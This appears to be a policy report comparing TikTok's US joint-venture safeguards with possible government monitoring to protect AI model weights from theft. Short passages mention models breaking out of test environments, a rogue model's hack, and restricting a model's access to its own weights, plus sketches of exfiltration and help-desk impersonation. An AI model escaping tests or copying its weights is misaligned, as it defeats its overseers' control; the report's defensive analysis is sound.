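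The joint venture promises to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American users' data in its founding announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. A recommendation system consists of software and numbers that the software learns from users' behaviour. Retraining replaces the numbers but may leave the software's design unchanged. If the unchanged design gives less weight to videos that many people report as offensive, an organised campaign could still suppress a subject by reporting every video about it.

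### The controls compared

The table sets the draft agreement of August 2022 beside what the joint venture and officials have announced.

| Control | Draft agreement | Joint venture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hosting | Oracle's cloud in the United States | The same | Survived |
| Code review | Oracle, with deadlines, and a separate inspector | The joint venture, with Oracle's help, "on an ongoing basis" | Survived in part; deadlines unknown, no separate inspector announced |
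| Algorithm | ByteDance owned it; training in Oracle's cloud under USDS | ByteDance owns it and licenses it; the joint venture retrains it in Oracle's cloud | Largely survived; licence terms unknown |
| Staffing | Directors without ByteDance ties; government could object to them and to some staff | Majority-American board that includes TikTok's global chief executive | Ban on ByteDance ties gone; no government vetting announced |
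| Outside audit | A monitor, an annual auditor if CFIUS asked, and specialist auditors | Outside experts audit and certify the privacy and security program | Audit survived; no monitor announced |
| Reporting to government | Overseers had to report serious problems, often within a day | No duty announced | Unknown |
| Publication | Agencies could publish some uncorrected faults in the algorithm | Transparency reports and outside certifications | New promise; contents unknown |

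The loss of the staffing rules is probably the clearest change. Under the draft, Shou Chew, who runs TikTok's global business, could not have sat on the USDS board. He now has one of the joint venture's seven board seats, although a White House official said ByteDance's director would not sit on the security committee. The chief executive, Adam Presser, and the chief security officer, Will Farrell, both came from TikTok. Their appointments make practical sense because few other people know the systems as well. But David Newman of the Justice Department had feared that USDS staff would defer to ByteDance, and employees can easily keep their old working habits after the shareholders change. Now, however, the new owners can dismiss a manager who defers too readily, and ByteDance no longer has the votes to prevent it.

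A monitor may exist even if none has been announced. MGX bought a large stake and a board seat in a company that holds sensitive personal data, which is the kind of foreign investment CFIUS can review. If the committee had required an agreement and a monitor for that purchase, it normally could not have disclosed them.

The promised certifications will cover only part of the risk. The joint venture says its security program will follow standards such as ISO 27001, which sets out how organisations should manage information security. An auditor can certify that the joint venture controls access to its databases without learning anything about why users see particular videos.

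### One copy or a continuing supply

In May 2026, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat who had opposed the 2024 law, complained that the joint venture had disclosed little about its safeguards in four months (Markey 2026). He asked Presser whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the source code or would continue to monitor and oversee it. He also asked whether the joint venture had finished reviewing the original code, which models it would retrain, and what data would flow back to ByteDance.

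How much monitoring TikTok still needs depends largely on whether ByteDance continues to supply code. If ByteDance supplied one copy and American engineers now write every change, the reviewers have a fixed amount of foreign code to examine. The review may take years, but the amount left to examine will shrink. If ByteDance keeps sending updates, the reviewers face the problem Newman described in 2024, and the change of owner does not make the code easier to review.

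Markey gave an example of the risk if ByteDance continued to supply code. The company might disguise a malicious change as an urgent security fix. The joint venture would have to either release it at once and risk letting in malicious code, or review it properly and leave users exposed to the supposed weakness in the meantime. Project Texas would have had a similar difficulty with updates to TikTok's server software.

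In its 2024 petition against the law, which Ballou quotes, TikTok argued that it could not separate quickly from ByteDance. It said a new team of engineers would need years to learn the code and would also need ByteDance's software tools, "which the Act prohibits". TikTok had reason to exaggerate because it was trying to get the law struck down. Still, its argument casts doubt on whether the joint venture could run the app alone from its first day.

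### Oracle as owner and guard

Critics said the deal repeated a plan the government had already rejected. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's Role in TikTok Security Panned as Rerun of Flawed Plan* (2025) notes that Oracle and TikTok had already spent several years and billions of dollars protecting the same data. White House trade adviser Peter Navarro, by contrast, said Oracle would be "the great firewall of America". Fortune (2026) found that the joint venture largely follows Project Texas and differs mainly in ownership.

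The government's earlier argument supports the critics. At the 2024 appeals court hearing, its lawyers said that TikTok's recommendations originated in China, that engineers there updated the system daily, and that Oracle had no real possibility of reviewing it, Tech Policy Press reported. A year later, officials presented Oracle's inspection of the algorithm as one of the deal's main protections. Retraining the algorithm in the United States may have made the inspection easier, but officials have not published anything that shows by how much.

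Oracle now hosts the app, helps review its code, owns 15 percent of it and has an executive on its board. The stake, worth about $2.1 billion at Vance's valuation, gives Oracle a stronger reason to look for leaks than it had as a contractor, because a scandal over Chinese access could destroy its investment. The board seat also gives it a vote on how to respond to any leaks.

However, an owner has less reason to tell anyone outside the company. Suppose Oracle's engineers discover that files have been going to Beijing for six months. Closing the route and telling the board would protect Oracle's investment, but telling the government or users might start an investigation and lower the company's value. A third-party monitor would have a duty to report the leak to the agencies. Oracle's stake may therefore make leaks more likely to be found and fixed, but less likely to be disclosed.

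### The administration's answer

The fullest public defence of the new structure is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). A separate 2022 law bans TikTok from federal devices if ByteDance, or a company it owns, develops or provides the app. The office, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, concluded in July that the ban no longer applied. It reasoned that one company owns another only if it holds a controlling stake. ByteDance does not have enough votes to change the board or undo its security policies, so in the office's view its 19.9 percent stake makes no practical difference.

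This reply answers Newman's objection that USDS would have depended too much on ByteDance. Most of the joint venture's directors now represent other investors, who can refuse ByteDance.

Besides ownership, the office cited Oracle's secure cloud, a ban on direct access by ByteDance staff, and audits by outside experts. It acknowledged that its reading of the law could be "called into question" if the facts did not show that Americans controlled the joint venture in practice. So even the administration's case for the new owners depends partly on someone checking what they do.

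The office relied for those facts on a letter that the joint venture's general counsel sent to the White House in March. The opinion cites no government inspection or auditor's report. It also does not address whether the algorithm licence is the kind of cooperation that the 2024 law forbids, because it treats the President's approval of the deal as settled. According to Canadian Lawyer, the government is reportedly collecting a multibillion-dollar fee from the investors, which would give it a financial interest in a deal it also had to judge.

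On August 10, Vought told agencies they could use TikTok on government devices (*Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026). Techdirt objected that ByteDance still owned a significant stake and that users had never had to switch to a new app (*Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again*, 2026). Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, saw "very little benefit for very high risk" (quoted in EPIC's *FedScoop*, 2026).

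The Justice Department has also tried to end an older check on TikTok, the 2019 court settlement over children's data. Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that the judge said he would not end it just because the department asked, since it had given him no information about why he should. CFIUS, by contrast, can end a confidential agreement without explaining why to a judge or the public.

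### The engineers' challenge

Two California software engineers, Zhaocheng Anthony Tan and Garrett Reid, asked the D.C. Circuit on March 5, 2026, to declare the TikTok deal unlawful. They own shares in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, and say the deal cost them money (Culhane, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Sale of TikTok's US Entity*). A former ByteDance employee, using the name John Doe, later joined them.

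Doe's allegations are the most detailed public account of how the joint venture works. According to the amended petition, the joint venture's data scientists are largely new and need help from ByteDance staff, some of them in China, to write searches of American user data, and they often send the results to ByteDance for testing and fixing features. The joint venture and ByteDance also allegedly share lawyers, personnel staff and office software, and approve new features together.

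This account and the joint venture's letter to the White House could both be true. The letter says ByteDance staff may not "directly" access or retrieve data from the secure environment. If an American employee runs a search that a colleague in Beijing helped write, and then emails the colleague the totals, nobody at ByteDance has entered the environment. The security risk would depend on how detailed the totals were, which a monitor could check by reading the searches and emails.

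Doe lost his job and holds ByteDance shares that he says the deal made less valuable, so he has a grievance and a financial interest. The petition's other evidence is public but weaker. The American app stores list a ByteDance subsidiary as TikTok's publisher, and the app has the same identification number in Apple's American store as in its stores in Russia, Iraq and several other countries. But the same app could still connect American users to separate servers, as it did under Project Texas.

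The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit has not ruled on any of this. Its *Tan v. Trump April 29 Per Curiam Order* (2026) let Doe join under a pseudonym and refused, for now, to speed up the case. The government then asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the engineers had sued too late and had suffered no injury that a court could remedy (Foretek, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*, 2026).

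The law allows 90 days for a challenge. The government counts from the September 2025 order, which came 161 days before the suit, while the engineers count from the January 2026 closing, which came 42 days before it. On July 20 the court left the timing question to the panel that will hear the main case. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The engineers could lose on timing or lack of injury without any judge deciding whether the algorithm licence is legal.

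### End dates and special shares

A sale seems to suit the America First Investment Policy of February 2025, which prefers concrete steps that a company can complete over open-ended agreements. ByteDance only had to reduce its stake once, and anyone can verify that it did. Freshfields reads the policy as a reason to avoid permanent conduct rules for investors from any country when a finite step or another law can address the risk.

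The TikTok deal only partly fits that description. The share transfer has ended, but the code review, the retraining and the limits on data have no announced end date. An open-ended agreement would have imposed much the same duties, except that the company's owners now appear to supervise most of them. A more consistent plan would have set a deadline for the joint venture to replace ByteDance's code and required outside review until then.

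The government used a third method at US Steel. President Biden blocked the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in January 2025. President Trump allowed it that June, after the companies signed a national security agreement and gave the government a special share, often called a golden share. The share lets the President appoint one director and veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending production abroad or closing plants before agreed dates. The policy prefers dated commitments like the companies' promise of about $11 billion in new investment by 2028, but the golden share is permanent.

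A veto works well when the decision is hard to hide. Thousands of workers would notice if US Steel closed a mill, so the government hardly needs a monitor to find out. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected. A special share in TikTok could have let the President veto a move away from Oracle's cloud, but it would not have revealed that an engineer was emailing search results to Beijing. It would also have given him a say in running a platform for political speech, which was one of the D.C. Circuit's worries about Project Texas.

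### What would show that the new structure works better

The joint venture grew out of USDS and kept its Oracle systems, so a reviewer can compare the periods before and after the change of owner. Its records should show how often ByteDance asked for American data in 2025, when it still owned the business, and in 2026. They may also show how many requests the American staff refused. If, for example, ByteDance made 400 similar requests in each year and refusals rose from 20 to 80, the new owners probably made the staff more willing to refuse. The reviewer would have to compare requests of the same kind, since refusals could also rise because ByteDance started asking for more.

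That would show whether ownership changed the staff's behaviour, but not whether a monitor would have done better. To estimate that, a reviewer with no stake in TikTok could examine a random sample of the transfers that the joint venture approved. A permanent monitor would have added little if almost none of them broke the rules. If many did, the new owners would have missed or tolerated breaches that a monitor might have reported.

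The joint venture could answer some simpler questions without helping an attacker, such as whether ByteDance still writes any of the code, when Oracle finished its first full review, and whether anyone at ByteDance can boost a video's reach in the United States. The announcement gives the joint venture the final decision on moderation but does not mention boosting, and ByteDance's side of the business still runs marketing. If ByteDance's staff can still boost videos, they could influence what Americans watch without accessing protected data or changing the code.

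## Whether such agreements could protect AI model weights

Officials distrusted TikTok because of its owner, ByteDance, but a US AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has no comparable owner. The most likely thieves of its model weights are hackers working for a foreign state, or an employee recruited by that state. The company would be the victim of the theft, so its interests mostly match the government's.

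Two incidents in October 2026 illustrate these threats, though neither is known to have exposed any weights. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room, but the company had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The criminal complaint gives no purpose for the recordings. Later that month, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). Anthropic said nobody had reached its weights or source code (AiSeek, *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours*, 2026).

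This difference in threat makes a monitor's job easier. David Newman of the Justice Department worried that nobody could tell an innocent request from ByteDance apart from one that served Chinese intelligence. An AI company's managers would want to know if someone had copied the weights, so they have good reason to help a monitor. An individual employee's motives could still be unclear, since an engineer who copies weights to a test server may be fixing a fault or working for a spy. But the company can forbid such copies and still run its business, whereas TikTok could not operate without exchanging data with ByteDance.

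The company and the government can still disagree about whether security controls are worth their cost. Suppose extra controls would cost $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 5 percent. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion, the controls would save it only $50 million a year on average, so it will not buy them. If the theft would also do $10 billion of harm to everyone else, the controls would save $550 million a year in total and be worth buying. A binding agreement could require the company to buy them.

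They can also disagree after a theft. The company wants to find and close the leak, but it may not want its investors, customers or regulators to know.

### Which laws could require an agreement

CFIUS can impose conditions only to address a risk that a foreign deal creates, so it has no authority over a hacker with no connection to an investor. Team Telecom works through FCC licences, so an AI company without one is outside its reach. Google and Meta have signed agreements with Team Telecom for undersea cables, but these protect the traffic on the cables.

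Foreign investment in AI companies gives CFIUS some power to protect model weights. MGX, the Abu Dhabi company that later bought into TikTok's joint venture, joined an OpenAI funding round in October 2024, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined one at Anthropic in September 2025. If such an investor wanted a board seat or access to technical secrets, CFIUS could review the deal and bar the investor from accessing the weights. It can also require a foreign investor to be completely passive, represented in the company's governance by a proxy holder or voting trustee.

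A monitor appointed under a national security agreement would have to examine who can access the model weights, and might well find forgotten accounts that a hacker could also use. But CFIUS could not require the company to fix a weakness unrelated to the investor. An investor that seeks neither influence over the company nor access to its secrets may avoid a review. CFIUS could already have signed an agreement with an AI company without the public knowing.

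The Commerce Department has more direct power over weights that leave the country. In January 2025, under President Biden, it published a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models and setting security conditions for large foreign data centers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. But the department kept its power to license exports of advanced chips, and that November it approved sales to two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, on the condition that they meet security and reporting requirements. A similar condition could require a monitor at a foreign data center where an American company runs its models, but it would not protect copies of the weights stored in the United States.

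Government contracts are more flexible, because a customer can ask for almost any security measure it is willing to pay for. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal oversight, notes that the Pentagon stations its own staff inside weapons makers' plants to watch the work as it happens. The Pentagon has less leverage over AI companies. According to the proposal, it spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence operations. A company that disliked the conditions could give up its share far more easily than ByteDance could its American users.

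States have passed their own laws. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. It does not require them to hire a monitor. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere. Illinois has also passed a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

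The nearest thing to a monitor that the leading companies have agreed to comes from a voluntary accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it with President Trump in September 2026, and it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

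Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding, so a company could miss the deadline without breaking the law. An auditor hired to monitor "model safety" might also test how the models behave but not whether someone could steal them.

### The SAFE AI Act and the other bills

None of these routes would cover all leading AI companies regardless of their owners and customers. Congress could pass a law that covers them all, and several proposals would let outsiders check the companies. None had passed by early December 2026.

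The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, goes furthest. The outline that Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on November 19 would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and create emergency authority to stop a dangerous model (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a fuller discussion draft, which followed the outline, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

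These evaluators would have two advantages over a CFIUS monitor. The company would not choose them, and their access would not depend on a foreign deal. But testing what a model can do takes different skills from checking who can copy it. Testing might need a biologist who can judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, while checking security needs people who know how to break into networks. The government could include the protection of weights in its safety standards, but it would then have to hire both kinds of expert.

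Testing a model before internal use would also help protect against theft. The company would learn how dangerous the model might be if stolen before copying it to thousands of servers, and could choose its defences accordingly.

Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the draft is that most measures other than the emergency powers would not take effect for 18 months. The emergency powers would start almost immediately. If the bill became law in March 2027, most of the other measures would start in September 2028.

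Two other bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would use private "independent verification organizations". The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, an earlier House draft that Trahan released in June with Representative Jay Obernolte, shows how this could work. Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed organisation to audit their compliance with the bill's transparency requirements. A federal center for AI standards would certify these organisations. This closely resembles third-party monitoring under CFIUS, because the company hires the firm and the government decides which firms qualify.

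Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). That rule would prevent the most direct conflict of interest, though an evaluator might still want to please a company that could hire it again. Within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, evaluators would have to report any imminent risk from a biological weapon, a model that evades its developer's controls, or a cyberattack. An employee who carried the weights out on a drive would not clearly fit any of these three categories. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might make stopping the release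 of a dangerous model harder than it is now.

### TikTok's controls applied to weights

Negotiators drafted TikTok's agreement to protect user data and videos. The table applies the agreement's controls to model weights, which is this report's own comparison and not a proposal by CFIUS, TikTok or any AI company.

| Control in the TikTok draft | Equivalent for model weights | Does it carry over? |
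|---|---|---|
| Only USDS staff handle protected data | A short list of people and programs that may open the weights | Yes, and without creating a new company |
| Agencies can object to managers and some staff | Background checks on people with access to weights | Partly |
| Oracle watches data that leaves the network | Limits and alarms on outgoing traffic | Yes, and it should work better |
| Oracle inspects the code that ByteDance writes | A second engineer approves changes to software that handles weights | Partly |
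| Overseers report serious threats within a day | The company and its monitor report a suspected theft within a day | Yes |
| The government can suspend the app | The government can halt the copying, use or release of a model | Partly, since it cannot recall stolen weights |

Project Texas needed a separate company because TikTok's existing staff answered to ByteDance, whereas an AI company needs only to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. Covering every place where the weights are kept would be harder. AI companies serve customers by running copies on many servers, some of which belong to cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. A monitor with rights only at the AI company could not inspect those servers, so the agreement would have to bind the cloud provider too, much as the draft TikTok agreement gave duties to Oracle.

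The access list would have to include software as well as people. Jacobs complained in November that companies' "own models break out of test environments", and a model that can reach its own weights might be able to copy them. Background checks don't work on models, so the company would have to restrict each model's access and log its actions, controls that Project Texas did not need.

Background checks make more sense for people, but vetting everyone at an AI company would take a long time and would achieve little if only a few dozen needed the weights. Nationality would also be a poor test, because a foreign state can bribe or threaten an American. Federal law generally stops employers from reserving jobs for US citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The companies therefore could not easily adopt a citizens-only rule under the voluntary accord, though a government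 contract could require one.

Background checks cover a person's past, but an employee may change after joining. In the OpenAI case, the evidence in the complaint came from the office. The complaint cites camera footage of the engineer near a room the engineer had no authority to enter, and questions put to an office software tool about meeting rooms and calendars. A monitor could usefully check whether a company reviews such records.

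Checks on outgoing data are better suited to protecting model weights than TikTok's user data. A few hundred user records fit in an email, and their theft can harm people, but a thief usually needs nearly all of a model's weights, which fill a very large file. A thief could copy a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the company limits unapproved outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than nine days, during which somebody may notice. A thief who found ten separate routes out could do it in under a day, so the limit is useful only if it covers the combined traffic on all routes. TikTok had the same difficulty in showing that its approved gateways were the only way out.

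The limit does not protect small amounts of information. An employee can describe a training method in conversation, and a recorder in a conference room would capture it. A competitor can also learn a good deal from a model's answers without access to the weights.

The software approval process would have to change more to protect model weights. Oracle had to inspect TikTok's code because officials distrusted ByteDance, which wrote it. An AI company writes much of its own code, and the danger is that a bribed engineer or a hacked supplier adds hidden code that copies the weights. The company could require a second engineer to approve each change and allow only digitally signed software to run on the servers that hold weights. Only the software on those servers would need these controls, so reviewers should have far less to read than the 2 billion lines of code that ByteDance reported to the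 government.

The one-day notice requirement should work for model weights almost unchanged, because early notice helps investigators trace a theft while the evidence is fresh and warn other companies that use the same software. According to AiSeek, Anthropic said it detected some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it and shut off the access the same day. A company that can respond that quickly can also send the government a short warning.

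AI companies' current reporting duties are looser. In October the White House task force on AI told companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). California's law requires most reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. But it makes a theft of weights reportable only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then the thief has had the weights for some time. A one-day rule for weights should cover suspected thefts, as the Momentus agreement covered potential violations.

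The power to order a halt would lose the most value if these agreements were used to protect model weights. Suspending TikTok would have stopped the flow of data to ByteDance, but shutting down an AI company's service does nothing to a copy of the weights that a thief already has. The power is more useful before a theft. If testers broke into a data center, the government could forbid the company to move a more capable model there until it had fixed the weakness. A House bill from July 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*), but its sponsors were responding to a hack by a rogue model rather than to the theft of weights.

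### Why compliance is not resistance

A monitor can confirm that a company does what it promised. This does not establish that the promised controls would stop a thief.

A company could comply fully with an agreement and still have its model weights stolen. Suppose the agreement requires two managers to approve every copy of the weights, and the monitor examines 500 copies and finds two approvals for each. An attacker then phones the help desk, pretends to be a manager who has lost a password, and gets a new one. The attacker does the same for a second manager, then uses both accounts to approve a 501st copy and takes it. The records for that copy would show two approvals, just like the records for the other 500.

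Some weaknesses can be found only by trying to break in. Cathedral's agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). A monitor who had checked only the company's own policies and staff accounts might have found them in good order. The intrusion also showed how long it took to get in and how much the company noticed, which a list of controls could not. It did not reach the weights, so it provides little evidence of how well Anthropic guards them.

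Even a series of failed test attacks is weak evidence that a company's defences are sound. Suppose each serious attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. Ten tests would all fail about 60 percent of the time, which might falsely reassure the company. A foreign state that made 50 such attempts would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that attempts are independent. In practice, attackers learn from their failures and companies repair what tests reveal, but a patient attacker still clearly has the advantage.

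An agreement could require the monitor to test the company's security. Ankura's monitors already try to break into companies' buildings and networks with permission. To test how well weights are protected, the company could store a worthless file of the same size behind the same defences, and a team hired by the monitor could try to steal it on a date unknown to the security staff. The result would be much more informative than a signed statement that the controls were in place. But the testers would have to be very good, and few private teams can do what a major intelligence service does.

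### How strong the defences are

In 2024 RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, published *Securing AI Model Weights* by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. The report gives companies and officials a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker the defences should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
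|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional who takes an easy opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

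The attacker's budget grows a thousandfold between the third level and the fifth, so a company that can stop criminals may still be far from stopping a determined state. RAND expected that reaching the fifth level would take years of further work and help from the national security agencies.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger security for its weights when it released Claude Opus 4. According to the company's policy at the time, these defences were meant to stop criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, among others, but not sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic. That is roughly RAND's third level, except that RAND's level also covers some of those insiders. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published a month earlier, the forecasting group AI Futures Project imagined that the leading AI company would still be at about the second level in early 2026.

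Anthropic's announcement described what the company was trying to achieve, and the AI Futures Project was guessing from outside. OpenAI's and Anthropic's statements of October 2026 do not establish how well the companies can protect their weights either, because they concern only what two intruders reached. A company may truthfully report that nobody took its weights in one incident but still be unable to stop a better attacker.

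In a September 2026 letter, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into whether AI companies followed "even their own commitments to security and safety". The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked Congress to make independent audits mandatory.

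### The case for using the model

A monitor would be useful even to a company that wants to protect its weights. Busy managers put off dull work, such as closing old accounts or moving a copy of the weights from a convenient server to a safer one. An outsider who asks about the same unfinished job every month makes it harder to keep putting off. Monitors are much better at catching such lapses than at detecting secret orders from a distrusted owner.

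*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* gives the most detailed version of this case. It proposes placing teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced AI, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether safeguards protect each model "from theft and misuse" during development. They would stay out of business decisions and content moderation. That limit would avoid much of the D.C. Circuit's concern about Project Texas, which would have given officials a continuing role in a platform for speech.

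The same proposal would have federal agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with safeguards for each level. This would help monitors because CFIUS negotiates each agreement separately, and two companies with the same risk may make different promises. With a common scale, a monitor could check every company that holds a similarly dangerous model against the same requirements, and officials could compare the results.

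Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, argued that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework", and that the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes to check their work". She was speaking about safety in general, but her point applies well to protecting weights, because a company cannot publish its defences for everyone to inspect.

These supporters, however, want government staff to do the checking and don't propose copying CFIUS. Federal examiners would not depend on the company for fees, but the government would have to find and keep them. CFIUS's record is discouraging, since Defense Department officers were handling almost twice as many agreements as they should. The task is more manageable for AI because there are far fewer leading AI companies than mitigation agreements, but those companies compete for the same security experts and can pay them much more.

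### The case against

A reasonable objection is that it is unclear what the monitor would measure. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, concluded that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including third-party audits and a "procurement gate" for government purchases, "rely on methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". If the agreement says only that security must be adequate, the monitor will check whatever is easy to check, such as staff training records, and a company could pass for years without making its model weights much harder to steal.

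This objection is stronger against a law that takes effect immediately than against monitoring itself. A monitor can find out how many people have access to the weights, or whether a test team broke in, without a complete theory of AI security. RAND's security levels also give testers a standard to test against. But nobody can certify that a company would withstand a state's best effort to steal the weights, because nobody outside such a state can fully reproduce that effort.

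The Trump administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, a preference the vice president praised when the White House announced the accord, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Cooperation makes more sense here than it did with ByteDance, because the AI companies want to keep their weights. It also takes effect sooner, since the companies should have their auditors more than a year before the SAFE AI Act's evaluators could start. The accord is weakest where security costs a company more than a theft would, because a nonbinding promise does not change that calculation.

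A monitor could also make theft easier. To do its job well, it needs to know where the weights are, who can open them and which weaknesses the company has not yet fixed. A foreign intelligence service would value the monitor's records almost as much as a recruit inside the company, and a firm that monitored all six signatories of the accord would hold such records for all of them. TikTok's monitor would have posed less of this risk, because the adversary that officials feared already owned the company.

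The agreement could reduce this danger by keeping the monitor's notes on the company's premises, much as TikTok's transparency centers were meant to keep its source code on site. It could also bar any one firm from monitoring several AI companies, and require the monitor's staff to pass the same checks as employees with access to weights. The monitor should never need a copy of the weights, because it can check the security controls without having access to what they protect.

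## What the public could learn from monitors inside an AI company

Suppose an AI company signs an agreement with the government that lists 20 controls to protect its model weights, such as a limit on outgoing traffic and a second approval for every copy. The company then announces that its weights are safe from theft by foreign governments. Six months later, a monitor finds that 10 of the 20 controls are missing and tells the officials responsible for the agreement.

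Those officials now know that the company had no good basis for its announcement. Whether anyone else finds out depends on how much the government publishes. The table compares four levels of disclosure. It assumes that six companies, including this one, made 20 promises each and that the other five kept all of theirs.

| What the government publishes | What outsiders see | What an attacker gains | Is the claim exposed? |
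|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The company's announcement | Nothing | Only if someone leaks the finding |
| Yearly totals without names | 10 of 120 controls are missing | Almost nothing | No |
| The agreement, but no reports | The 20 promises | An outline of the planned defences | Only if the promises are too weak to support it |
| A verdict on each promise, without sensitive detail | Ten promises kept, ten not | Some idea of where to look, until the company makes repairs | Yes |

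### If the government publishes nothing

A customer who reads the announcement can't distinguish this company from one that has all 20 controls, because both could make the same announcement. The government's silence doesn't help either, because confidentiality rules like those of CFIUS would keep it silent whether the report was good or bad. A customer who knows about the monitor might even trust the announcement more, wrongly assuming that the monitor would have objected if it were false.

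Investors would learn little more. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company could give that warning whether its defences were excellent or poor.

Critics would have to rely on leaks, as they did with TikTok. Duball also describes a *New York Times* report, based partly on company emails, that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Leaks like this are valuable, but they come late and depend on an employee taking a risk.

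Allied governments might learn more about the company's security than the public, including its American customers, because American officials could brief them privately.

### Yearly totals without names

The totals would show that about 8 percent of the promised controls were missing. A customer of the weak company would guess that it lacked one or two controls, when it lacked ten. Customers of the other five would think their companies were slightly worse than they really were.

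Totals are more useful for judging the monitoring system as a whole. If the number of missing controls fell from 30 to 10 over three years, legislators would have some evidence that the monitors were helping, provided the promises had not become easier to keep.

With only six companies, leaving out the names would not guarantee anonymity. The five with clean records would have good reason to advertise them, and anyone could then work out that the sixth company was missing all ten controls. The government would have to either forbid companies from publishing their own results or accept that the totals might identify the worst one. CFIUS has less of this problem because its totals cover more than 200 agreements.

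### A public agreement with private reports

If an AI company's agreement were public, as many of Team Telecom's are, experts could judge whether its controls could stop a foreign state. For example, if the agreement placed no duties on the cloud provider that stores copies of the weights, experts could challenge it as soon as it was announced.

In the example, the 20 promises are good ones, so an expert who read only the agreement would probably conclude that the company was well defended. The expert could not discover that the company had failed to install the controls. Publishing the agreement alone could therefore make the false claim more convincing.

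An attacker who learned that every copy needs two approvals would know to target two managers. A major intelligence service could probably find this out anyway, for instance from a former employee, but publishing it might save a criminal gang several weeks. The government could keep the details most useful to attackers, such as locations and the names of security products, in a private annex.

### A published verdict on each promise

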